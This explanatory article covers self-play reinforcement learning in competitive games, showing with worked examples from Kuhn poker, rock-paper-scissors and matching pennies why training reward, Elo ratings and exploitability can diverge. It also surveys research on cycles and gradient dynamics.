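# Training reward and exploitability in self-play reinforcement learning

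## What do training reward and testing reward mean in self-play?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. In self-play, the program learns a competitive game by playing against itself, or against versions of itself saved earlier in training, so nobody has to supply an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method's use in Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced play beyond human expertise.

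Progress in self-play is hard to measure because the reward depends on the opponent as much as on the learner, and the opponent keeps changing. *ELO Rating System*, a manual page for the machine-learning toolkit from the game-engine company Unity, says that cumulative reward "may not be a meaningful metric" of progress in adversarial games. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, point to a worse problem: some programs are highly capable against ordinary opponents but fail catastrophically against opponents trained explicitly to beat them.

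Training reward is the average reward the program earns against the opponents it meets in training. Testing reward is the average reward it earns after training, with its learning switched off, against an opponent trained to beat it.

### Games, policies and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given situation, while a stochastic policy randomises.

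Randomising matters most under imperfect information, where players cannot see everything relevant, such as the opponent's cards. Rock-paper-scissors can also be treated as a game of imperfect information. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a standard software library for research on games, recasts it as a game in which the first player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down. What a player knows at a decision point, such as their own card and the bets so far, is called their information state, and the policy must be the same in all positions that share an information state.

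Kuhn poker is about the smallest game that shows all this. The deck holds a King, a Queen and a Jack. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player may check or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player may check or bet, and if they bet, the first player folds or calls. If neither player folds, the higher card wins. The game has twelve information states, six for each player.

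A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone, so each is a best response to the other. In Kuhn poker, equilibrium play requires the second player to bluff by betting one time in three when holding a Jack after the first player checks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a family of equilibrium policies for the first player, with bluffing probabilities from zero to one third. Acting first is a disadvantage, so with any of these policies the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to an equilibrium opponent.

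### Three kinds of training reward

A rising reward in self-play means little unless you know who the opponent was. It may have been the current copy of the policy, a lagged copy from earlier in training, or a pool of old checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points.

Against the current copy, the answer is always zero. Write J(π1, π2) for the average reward of the player in the first seat, when π1 is the policy in that seat and π2 the policy in the second. One network normally plays both seats, so π stands for the pair. Now let π play its own copy and alternate seats. In half the games the learner sits first and earns J(π1, π2). In the other half it sits second and earns −J(π1, π2), because the game is zero-sum. The average is

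[J(π1, π2) − J(π1, π2)] / 2 = 0.

The calculation doesn't depend on the quality of π. A network with random weights scores zero against itself, and so does a perfect equilibrium policy. A real training curve will fluctuate around zero through luck, or around one half if it shows the win rate in a game without draws.

*Best Response Shaping* (2024) contains a formal version for symmetric games, with the corollary that the gradient of this reward is also zero. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises the reward fastest. If both copies change in the same way at once, no direction raises the reward. Learning still happens because a self-play algorithm treats the opponent as fixed and improves only the learner. The opponent then receives the same update, and the score returns to zero.

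When the opponent is an earlier copy of the policy, the win rate can rise as the policy improves. In *ARAC* (2025), which concerns adversarial games on graphs, the policy's win rate against the version that began self-play started at about 0.5, since the two were identical, and reached nearly 0.8 after some 25 rounds of updates. The paper takes this as a sign of robustness to diverse adversaries, but one opponent that had stopped learning is weak evidence for that. The paper gives better evidence by matching versions from different rounds against one another. Later versions consistently beat earlier ones, which counts against the idea that the policy was only trading one weakness for another among those versions. However, all of these opponents came from the same run, and none had trained to beat the final policy.

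Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to draw an opponent from a pool of checkpoints. As they describe it, fictitious self-play draws uniformly from all past versions. Another scheme draws only from recent ones. Prioritised schemes favour some opponents over others, for example by weighting each one by (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's win rate against it and p is a positive number, so that hard opponents come up more often. Switching from uniform sampling to this weighting would lower a policy's training reward even if the policy had not changed. Training rewards from different algorithms are therefore not comparable, even on the same game.

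Software often mixes these opponents. With the default settings in Unity's *Training Configuration File*, the learner faces the latest policy with probability 0.5 and otherwise one of the last ten snapshots. The resulting reward averages the reward against the latest policy, which is near zero by construction, and the reward against the snapshots, which measures recent progress.

Training against old checkpoints can also lower a policy's win rate. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares training opponents for policies learning the card game Big 2. With PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, training against the current policy gave a 43.5% win rate against a scripted player named Smart, while training against checkpoints gave 40.6%. The paper's explanation is that old checkpoints make mistakes the policy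 can already exploit, so playing them wastes part of a limited training budget, but it adds that the variety might make the policy more robust with longer training. Smart was neither a training opponent in these two runs nor trained to beat the policy, so these win rates measure neither training reward nor testing reward. Results against such outside players are common in the literature and easy to mistake for testing reward.

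### Testing reward and exploitability

To measure testing reward, researchers freeze a policy and train an exploiter, an opponent whose sole aim is to beat that one policy. A perfect exploiter would play a best response from each seat. What it earns on average is the policy's exploitability, for which Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the formula

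expl(π) = [max J(π1', π2) − min J(π1, π2')] / 2.

The primes mark the exploiter's policies. In the first term, the exploiter takes the first seat and picks π1' to maximize J. In the second term, it takes the second seat and picks π2' to minimize J, since J is its opponent's reward. Dividing by two averages over the two seats.

The testing reward is the policy's reward in these same games. In the first seat, the policy earns min J(π1, π2'), and in the second it earns −max J(π1', π2). The average of the two is −expl(π). The testing reward against a perfect exploiter can never be positive, because the exploiter can always copy the policy and break even. It is zero only when the exploiter can't do better than copying the policy in either seat, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

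Kuhn poker is small enough to work through an example by hand. One honest policy bets or calls with a King and otherwise checks or folds. Against a copy of itself, it earns an average of zero in each seat. In the first seat, that is better than the −1/18 average of equilibrium play.

The honest policy bets only with a King and folds to a bet after checking, so an exploiter in the second seat folds to every bet and bets after every check. It loses one chip in a third of the hands and wins one chip in the rest, for an average gain of 1/3 of a chip per hand. In the first seat, the exploiter gains only 1/6 of a chip per hand. It wins one chip with a King and breaks even with a Queen by checking and folding to any bet. With a Jack it bluffs, losing half a chip on average instead of the whole chip it would lose by checking.

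| Seat of the honest policy | Average reward against its own copy | Average reward against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1/3 |
| Second | 0 | −1/6 |
| Both, in equal shares | 0 | −1/4 |

The exploitability is a quarter of a chip per hand, or a quarter of the ante, and the training reward against the current copy does not show it.

Some papers report NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) explains that NashConv is twice the exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game. It writes the two gains as max J(π1', π2) − J(π1, π2) and J(π1, π2) − min J(π1, π2'), so the J(π1, π2) terms cancel when the gains are added. Readers comparing numbers across papers need to check which of the two measures each paper plots.

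Exploitability measures how safe a policy is, and a policy with zero exploitability does not necessarily win the most. In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) call the equilibrium view of poker pessimistic because it assumes an optimal opponent, and a player who studies real opponents' weaknesses can earn more. Rudolph and colleagues reply, in effect, that a designer seldom knows which opponents a policy will meet, and that in complex games policies with low exploitability tend to win reliably anyway.

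In large games, finding a perfect exploiter, or best response, is usually impractical, so researchers train an approximate one instead. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on fighting games such as Street Fighter, freezes a policy, trains a PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stops improving, and reports the exploiter's success rate. A trained exploiter can miss weaknesses that a best response would find, so a low success rate does not prove that the policy is hard to exploit.

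### Two meanings of "single policy"

People often blame exploitability on using a single policy. "Single policy" can mean that one network plays after training, or that all the opponents during training were current or recent versions of one network.

The number of networks used in training can differ from the number of policies tested or deployed. Czempin and Gleave train a policy against a population of separately trained opponents, then test that single policy. Someone could also run ordinary self-play with one network, save every version, and deploy a random mixture of them. "Single-policy training" here means that the opponents were current or recent versions of one network and that its last version is the one in use.

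A single network can still randomise, so deploying only one is not in itself a handicap. The network outputs action probabilities, and an equilibrium policy for Kuhn poker needs only the right probabilities at each information state. More generally, Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in a finite game whose players remember what they have seen and done, any random mixture of whole policies has an equivalent single policy that randomises move by move. A large enough network could in principle represent that policy, but training may not find it. Rudolph and colleagues note that some methods that learn the value of each action can express only deterministic policies, so they cannot learn a policy that has to randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, every deterministic policy is maximally exploitable.

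### Larger test games

Leduc poker, or Leduc hold'em, adds a second round of betting to the Kuhn design. Southey and colleagues built it to keep the strategy of full-size poker in a game of manageable size. The deck has six cards, three ranks in two suits. Each player puts in one chip and receives one private card, and a round of betting follows. The dealer then turns up one public card, and the players bet again. Raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets per round. At the showdown, a player whose private card pairs the public card wins. If neither player has a pair, the higher private card wins. *StratFormer* (2026) counts 936 information states in the game, few enough for a computer to find exact best responses.

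Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe are versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which neither player sees where the other has moved. In 3x3 Hex, the players take turns filling cells on a rhombus of hexagons. One tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, the other the left edge to the right, and a draw is impossible. In the hidden-move versions of both games, a player discovers an opponent's move only by trying a cell the opponent already holds. That player then chooses another cell under the classical rules, but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules.

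Rudolph and colleagues computed the sizes of these games and the value of moving first, which is the first player's average reward when both sides play an equilibrium:

| Game | Information states | Value of the first seat |
|---|---|---|
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 6.07 million | 1.00 |
| 3x3 Dark Hex, abrupt | 27.33 million | 0.38 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 5.99 million | 0.67 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, abrupt | 23.31 million | 0.55 |

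In classical 3x3 Dark Hex, the first player can force a win despite the hidden moves. A policy that wins every game from the first seat may have learned a great deal or may have met a weak opponent, and those wins alone don't show which. The exploitability formula therefore averages over both seats.

### Three claims about the gap

The complaint that self-play reward misleads can mean any of the following, in rising order of severity.

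1. Training reward carries no information about exploitability.
2. Exploitability fails to fall as training reward rises.
3. Exploitability rises as training reward rises.

When reward is measured against the current copy, the first claim is true by arithmetic, and the other two do not apply because that reward never rises. All three need to be tested when the opponent is a lagged copy or a pool of checkpoints.

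The claims are ordered by severity, and the later ones don't necessarily imply the earlier ones. If exploitability reliably rose with training reward, the reward would be quite informative, because a researcher could treat a higher reward as a sign of greater exploitability. The claims also need different evidence. One strong program that loses to an exploiter shows that a high training reward doesn't guarantee safety, but not whether the program was even easier to beat earlier in training. Testing the second and third claims requires measuring exploitability at several points in the same run.

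*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) did roughly that for Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against its current policy. Exploiters earned about 1.0 units per round when trained against a checkpoint from only 10,000 steps into the run, and about 0.25 when trained against much later checkpoints. Exploiters only approximate a best response, so part of that drop could be because they struggled to learn against a better player. Even so, the result is evidence against treating either the second or the third claim as a general law of self-play.

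## How can a policy keep winning in training and stay easy to beat?

A policy can beat each opponent it trains against and remain easy to beat if every gain against one opponent brings a loss against another. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose that in each round of self-play, the learner finds a best response to its own policy from the previous round.

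### A cycle with no progress

If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again.

| Version | Move | Reward against the previous version | Reward against the version two back | Reward against an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | – | −1 |
| 2 | Paper | +1 | – | −1 |
| 3 | Scissors | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Rock | +1 | −1 | −1 |
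| 5 | Paper | +1 | −1 | −1 |

In each round, the learner starts as a copy of its opponent, scores zero, and climbs to +1, so the learning curve looks like a success every time. But the final reward is the same in every round, so it can't be used to measure exploitability, which stays at its maximum throughout.

Matches against individual older versions reveal the circling, because each version loses to the one two back and draws with the one three back. But the wins and losses nearly cancel when averaged over all earlier versions, so the average reward shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. The equilibrium policy, which plays each move a third of the time, would also score zero against that pool, so the average doesn't distinguish the safest policy from a maximally exploitable one.

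The mixture of all the versions comes close to the equilibrium, so in this game the problem is using the last policy instead of the mixture. Gradient-based algorithms shift the probabilities gradually instead of jumping to a best response, but they can also cycle.

Even a small change to the rules makes rock-paper-scissors less cyclic. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) trains PPO policies on ten repetitions of the game with a memory of the last three exchanges, and describes this version as highly but not fully cyclic.

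### A cycle inside a game of skill

In most games, practice brings some improvement against everyone. To model this, give each policy a skill level s between 0 and 1, and a mixture p of rock, paper and scissors. When it meets an opponent with skill s' and mixture p', it earns

(s − s')/2 + ½ pᵀAp',

where A is the payoff matrix of rock-paper-scissors, so pᵀAp' is the average result of that game between the two mixtures. In chess terms, s might stand for accurate calculation and p for the choice of opening. Each term can add or subtract at most half a point. The equilibrium policy has s = 1 and plays the three moves equally often.

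Suppose the first checkpoint has s = 0 and a uniform mixture. An exploiter with full skill earns 0.5 from the difference in skill and nothing from the cycle, because every move does equally well against a uniform mixture. So the checkpoint's testing reward is −0.5.

Training then produces a policy with s = 0.8 that always plays rock. Against the first checkpoint, it earns 0.8/2 + 0 = +0.4. A fully skilled exploiter that always plays paper reduces its reward to (0.8 − 1)/2 − ½ = −0.6. Reward against the first checkpoint has risen from 0 to +0.4, while testing reward has fallen from −0.5 to −0.6.

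The first checkpoint plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, so all three moves do equally well against it and the reward from those games is s/2 for any p. That reward doesn't discourage a drift towards pure rock.

The general formula for exploitability in this game is

(1 − s)/2 + m(p)/2,

where m(p) is the most that any single move earns on average against p. It is 0 for the uniform mixture and 1 for a pure move. Exploitability falls only when skill rises by more than m(p) does. In the example, skill rose by 0.8 and m(p) by 1.

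The same game can also produce stretches in which both rewards improve:

| Policy | Reward against the first checkpoint | Reward against the previous checkpoint | Testing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0, uniform | 0 | – | −0.5 |
| s = 0.8, rock | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| s = 0.9, paper | +0.45 | +0.55 | −0.55 |
| s = 1, scissors | +0.5 | +0.55 | −0.5 |
| s = 1, uniform | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Testing reward and the reward against the first checkpoint both rise from the second row to the fourth. By the fourth row, the policy has reached full skill but is exactly as exploitable as when it started. The last step removes all of its exploitability, and the reward against the previous checkpoint drops from +0.55 to 0. A learner that maximises training reward would not take that step, because switching from scissors to rock would earn +0.5.

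### The transitive and cyclic parts of a game

The toy game has its two parts built in, but Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits in a similar way. Write φ(v, w) for what policy v earns against policy w, and let f(v) be the average of φ(v, w) over all opponents w. The transitive part of the game is f(v) − f(w), a difference between two ratings. The cyclic part is the remainder:

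φ(v, w) − [f(v) − f(w)].

For every v, the remainder averages to zero over all opponents. The first term averages to f(v), which cancels the second, and f itself averages to zero because one player's gain is always another's loss. In the cyclic part, a policy's wins against some opponents therefore exactly balance its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that self-play relies on the transitive part, since it is based on the assumption that a policy that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier policies.

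A single rating per player can miss many cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) puts the cyclic part of the results among m players at (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 dimensions. Results among ten players have 45 dimensions, one for each pairing. Ratings account for 9 of them and cycles for the other 36, though actual results may not involve all 36.

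The split also depends on which policies are in the population. With only rock and paper, paper always wins and the game looks perfectly transitive. Adding scissors makes it perfectly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has observed.

The checkpoints from a self-play run are similar to one another, and *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024) finds that populations of similar agents are highly transitive in expectation. This happens, for example, when payoffs change smoothly with a policy's parameters. Payoffs are then nearly linear over short distances, so the same small change in parameters improves a policy against all nearby opponents. So if later checkpoints consistently beat earlier ones, that is only weak evidence that they would also beat less similar opponents.

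*The Network HHD* (2020), a mathematical study of cycles in tournaments, describes the same problem in terms of correlation. A tournament is more cyclic when A's performance against B is less correlated with its performance against C. If B is a training opponent and C is an exploiter, a weak correlation means that training reward poorly predicts testing reward. The prediction is worse for an exploiter than for a randomly chosen C, because the exploiter is trained to find the places where the two results differ.

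### What Elo ratings leave out

The Elo system, devised for chess, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If i has rating r_i and j has rating r_j, the predicted probability that i wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_i − r_j)/400)).

In Elo, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo predicts a match only from the difference between the two players' ratings, so it cannot represent a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, note that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so the prediction for every match is 50%, although paper always beats rock. They also show that some set of Elo ratings can reproduce the true win probabilities if and only if, for every three players i, j and k, the odds that i beats j, that j beats k and that k beats i multiply to one.

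Balduzzi and colleagues use published results for Go programs to show that Elo ratings fail to capture cycles. Two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, formed a cycle with a third program, Zen. One version used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which proposes moves. The paper compares Elo with an extension that captures cycles by adding a short vector to each player's rating.

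| Match | Observed win rate of the first player | Elo's prediction | Prediction of the extended rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Policy network against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Zen against value network | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches.

The choice of matches in self-play can make this worse. In a cyclic game, for example, each new version might win 90% of its games against the last. If the ratings come only from matches between neighbouring versions, those matches never form a loop, so Elo fits the results perfectly and adds about 382 points per version without limit. Matches between all versions would reveal the cycle and bring the ratings closer together.

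Adding many copies of one agent also inflates the rating of any agent that beats it, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out. A self-play run can produce many near-copies, since neighbouring checkpoints often play alike.

A rising Elo rating is therefore evidence of progress in the transitive part of a game, at least when the matches cover a varied set of opponents. If the cyclic part is large, the rating is weak evidence of how exploitable the policy is. The size of the cyclic part at each level of play is a separate empirical question.

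### The claim that cycles are widest at middling skill

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling at that skill. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because few policies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another. It narrows again towards the top, where outcomes depend mostly on skill.

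If the claim is right, Elo should be least reliable at middling ratings and more reliable near the top. Cycles would hinder self-play mainly early in training.

Part of the support is a proof that enormous cycles exist. In a long game, two players can use their early moves to signal which policy each is following, while either can still win. They can then consult an agreed table of results, and the player it lists as the loser loses on purpose. If the early moves can encode n bits, the table can produce any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ policies. Czarnecki and colleagues compute 5.58 bits for tic-tac-toe, enough for any pattern among 47 policies, and at least 1,000 bits for Go, enough for a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. Nobody would play these policies in earnest, so the proof doesn't show that training runs into such cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't establish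 the shape of the top.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tests for the spinning-top shape in eight small board games and in the policies from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. For each board game, the researchers sampled about 1,000 players by varying the depth of a search algorithm and its random choices, including some players that tried to lose. They computed an equilibrium mixture over the whole sample and set aside the players in it as the first cluster. Repeating this on the remaining players gave a sequence of clusters from strong to weak. A large cluster means that many styles balance one another at that level. In all nine games, the largest clusters were in the middle of the sequence.

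They also ran a simple simulation of learning in which the learner repeatedly replaces its policy with the weakest one that beats it. With a population of one, the learner cycled in all nine games, but it reached the strongest policy in a purely transitive game that follows Elo's formula. Always choosing the weakest winner is a deliberately pessimistic model of greedy learning, and actual training may find stronger winners and escape some of the cycles.

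Data from human players support this. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) drew on over a billion games from two chess servers for *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. They measured cycling by the size of the clusters and the number of three-way cycles. Both measures peaked at roughly 1300 to 1700 Elo and fell on either side. Most players are also rated in that range, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles make it hard for players to improve beyond it, although the overlap alone doesn't establish a cause. *JiangJun* (2023), on a program for Chinese chess, reports a similar peak in more than 10,000 human games.

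The claim has limits that matter for exploitability. The experiments used Go boards of only 3x3 and 4x4. The AlphaStar policies came from training new agents to beat earlier ones, which Czarnecki and colleagues concede affected the shape they found. More importantly, the sampled search players and human records probably don't include an opponent trained to beat one particular strong player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. These opponents beat a superhuman program but lose to most amateurs.

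Some games don't have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, where each player secretly divides a fixed number of units among several fields, the clusters keep growing as play improves, because the best policy has to randomise over many arrangements. Czarnecki and colleagues found that Kuhn poker seems to follow the same pattern, so their argument that cycles fade with skill gives little reason to expect that in poker.

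### Circling with nothing hidden

Hidden information and simultaneous moves make cycles common, but self-play can cycle without either. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives an example in which both players see everything. The first player moves left or right. The second player then chooses a or b after left, and c or d after right. Self-play cycles if, for example, the second player wins at a and c and the first player wins at b and d. The second player can always win by answering left with a and right with c.

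Suppose the second player's policy is instead to answer left with a and right with d, and let the players respond to each other in turn:

1. The first player's best response is to move right and win at d.
2. The second player now needs to answer right with c. Any answer to left is equally good, because the opponent never moves left, so the policy may switch that answer to b.
3. The first player moves left and wins at b.
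4. The second player goes back to answering left with a, and may let the answer to right slip back to d.

Both players are now back to the policies they started with. After each of its own updates, the second player wins every game, yet its policy always contains a blunder that an exploiter can reach by changing one move. Averaging the second player's policies doesn't fix this as it did in rock-paper-scissors. A half-and-half mixture of the two policies blunders half the time after either opening move, so the second player breaks even against an exploiter in a game it could always win.

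This happens because a best response only has to be good in positions that the current opponent reaches. Schmid notes that a sequence of best responses would arrive at optimal play if each one were also optimal in every position it never reaches, but this remedy works only with perfect information. He also proves that if a sequence of best responses converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium.

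Testing reward can also fail to reflect improvement in games like this, which have no randomness and always end in a win or a loss. A deterministic policy in a winning seat either wins against every opponent or loses to a perfect exploiter, so it can improve a great deal before its exploitability changes at all. Schmid remarks that a strong chess program with one beatable line has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns.

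### When the two rewards must rise together

In a purely transitive game, where φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), training reward against a fixed opponent is f(v) − f(w). The best exploiter is the policy with the highest rating, f*, so testing reward is f(v) − f*. The two rewards differ by a constant, so they rise together by equal amounts. If we remove the cyclic term from the toy game, moving from s = 0 to s = 0.8 still raises reward against the first checkpoint from 0 to +0.4, but testing reward now rises by the same amount, from −0.5 to −0.1.

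A weaker form of the result holds when reward increases with the difference in ratings, as in Elo: both rewards still rise, but by different amounts. The training reward soon flattens out against a much weaker opponent, because a player with an 800-point lead already wins 99% of the time. This is one reason to train against opponents that improve.

Training reward can rise while testing reward falls even when the policies don't form a cycle. In the original toy game, the full-skill exploiter that plays paper beats the rock player by 0.6 and the first checkpoint by 0.5, and the rock player beats the first checkpoint by 0.4. These three policies have a clear order, yet moving from the first checkpoint to the rock player raised training reward and lowered testing reward. If the margins were differences in ratings, the exploiter would beat the first checkpoint by 1.0, the sum of the other two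 margins. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often have a consistent order among players but margins that no single rating can reproduce.

Training reward can also fall while testing reward rises if the training opponent changes. If skill in the toy game without its cycle rises from 0 to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7, reward against the previous checkpoint falls from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05 as learning slows. Testing reward still improves at every step, from −0.5 to −0.15. The two rewards are certain to rise together only when the game is transitive in the rating sense and the training opponent stays fixed.

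## Why does gradient-based self-play circle instead of settling?

The cycles in rock-paper-scissors came from a learner that jumps straight to a best response. Real algorithms such as PPO shift the probabilities a little at a time, but small steps don't remove the cycle around the equilibrium. We can see why in a game with only two numbers.

### Following the gradient in matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Let x be the first player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails, so that x = 1 means always heads, x = −1 means always tails and x = 0 means an even mixture. Define y similarly for the second player. The first player's average reward is xy, and the second player's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0.

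An exploiter in the first seat shows whichever side the second player favours and earns |y|. In the second seat, it shows the opposite of what the first player favours and earns |x|. The exploitability of the pair is therefore (|x| + |y|)/2.

Now let both players follow the gradient. The reward xy rises with x at rate y, so the first player adds a small multiple of y to x. The second player wants xy to fall, so it subtracts a small multiple of x from y. With step size η, each update is

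x → x + ηy, y → y − ηx.

If the second player favors heads, the first player shifts towards heads too. The second player then has a reason to shift towards tails, and the first player has to follow. Each player adjusts to the other's current strategy, which has changed by the time the adjustment is complete.

The squared distance from the equilibrium after one update is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

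The cross terms 2ηxy and −2ηxy cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss. Every update therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²), which is always greater than 1. Here is a run with η = 0.1 that starts at (0.2, 0):

| Updates | x | y | Distance from equilibrium | First player's reward xy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
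| 20 | −0.09 | −0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 | 0.15 |
| 40 | −0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.02 | 0.17 |
| 80 | −0.04 | −0.30 | 0.30 | +0.01 | 0.17 |
| 100 | −0.28 | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.05 | 0.23 |

Exploitability more than doubles in 100 updates, while the first player's reward swings around zero. The average reward across both players is exactly zero throughout. Exploitability doesn't rise at every step, because it depends on the direction from the equilibrium as well as the distance. At distance r, it lies between r/2 and about 0.71r, so it still rises overall as r grows. After about 330 updates, the next step would take one of the players past a pure policy, so the algorithm has to shorten it.

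A smaller step size slows the drift away from the equilibrium but doesn't reverse it. With η = 0.1, one trip around the equilibrium takes about 63 updates and increases the distance from it by 37%. With η = 0.01, one trip takes about 628 updates and increases the distance by 3%. The same drift occurs when a policy plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself. Each gradient update multiplies the policy's distance from the uniform mixture by √(1 + 3η²) until some move's probability reaches zero.

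*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) explains the outward drift geometrically. With infinitely small steps, the players would move around a circle centred on the equilibrium. A real step follows a straight line along the tangent, so it always ends outside the circle.

They also show that the order of the updates matters. Suppose the second player updates after the first and reacts to the new x instead of the old one. In matching pennies, the quantity x² + y² + ηxy then stays constant as long as neither player reaches a pure policy. The policies therefore move around a closed ellipse, and exploitability neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. When a single network plays both seats, one update changes both players at once, which is closer to simultaneous updating, where the policies drift outwards.

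### How general is the circling?

Matching pennies is a special case of a much broader result. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of algorithms called follow-the-regularized-leader. A player adds up what each action would have earned so far, then chooses the policy that maximises this total minus a penalty that is usually smaller for mixed policies. One penalty gives a form of gradient descent, and another gives multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by e^(η × reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

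Their main theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, meaning one that gives every action positive probability, and assumes that learning is continuous, with infinitely small steps. Almost every run is then recurrent, meaning it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely many times. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

The proof combines two facts. If we plot the differences between the actions' accumulated rewards, a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as learning proceeds, so it can't shrink to a single point. Another quantity stays constant along each run, which keeps the run from escaping to infinity. In matching pennies with gradient descent, that quantity is x² + y² while both players are mixing, so the path is a circle.

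Most games also have actions that no equilibrium uses. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that the probabilities of these actions go to zero, after which the players keep cycling among the remaining actions. The algorithm settles only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure. Self-play can therefore discard bad actions without ever settling on how to mix the good ones, so an early fall in exploitability is no evidence that it will keep falling.

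Computers take finite steps, which push play away from equilibrium. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that in games with an interior equilibrium, multiplicative weights moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where at least one action has zero probability. The result extends to the rest of the follow-the-regularized-leader family and holds even when the players use different or decreasing step sizes. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung (2018) independently proved that multiplicative weights converges to the boundary with any constant step size.

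The path can also be chaotic. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) shows that, under multiplicative weights, the volume of a small cloud of starting points grows exponentially in the space of accumulated rewards. This holds when the step size η is small enough, every action keeps at least some minimum probability, and the game is not a trivial one in which each player has an action that is always best. Two runs that start almost identically then move apart within a time at most proportional to 1/η², so it is hard to predict where in the cycle a long run will be when training stops.

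These theorems assume that players know the exact average reward of each action, whereas reinforcement learning estimates rewards from sampled games. Sampling doesn't restore convergence, at least for multiplicative weights. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), players who update on sampled actions still spend almost all their time near the boundary, and once they leave any closed region inside it, their expected return time is infinite.

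None of these theorems covers a neural network trained with PPO on a game with many moves, but they do rule out the argument that small steps or low-noise gradient estimates are enough to make self-play converge. The algorithms are called "regularized", but their penalty applies to the total of all past rewards, so it limits how fast the policy moves without continually pulling it back towards a reference policy. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) proves that a penalty that does pull the policy back can make the last policy converge.

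### Why the average policy can still converge

In the matching pennies run, the last policy is far from equilibrium, but the average policy over the run is much closer because the swings towards heads and tails mostly cancel. Each update adds ηy to x, so the sum of all the y values is the total change in x divided by η. Over 100 updates, this gives an average y of −0.048, and the same reasoning gives an average x of −0.017. The exploitability of the average policy is therefore about 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the last policy.

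The general explanation uses regret. A player's regret after T rounds is what the best single policy would have earned against the same sequence of opponents, minus what the player earned. If the average regret (regret divided by T) shrinks towards zero, the player does about as well in the long run as someone who saw all the opponents in advance but had to choose one fixed policy.

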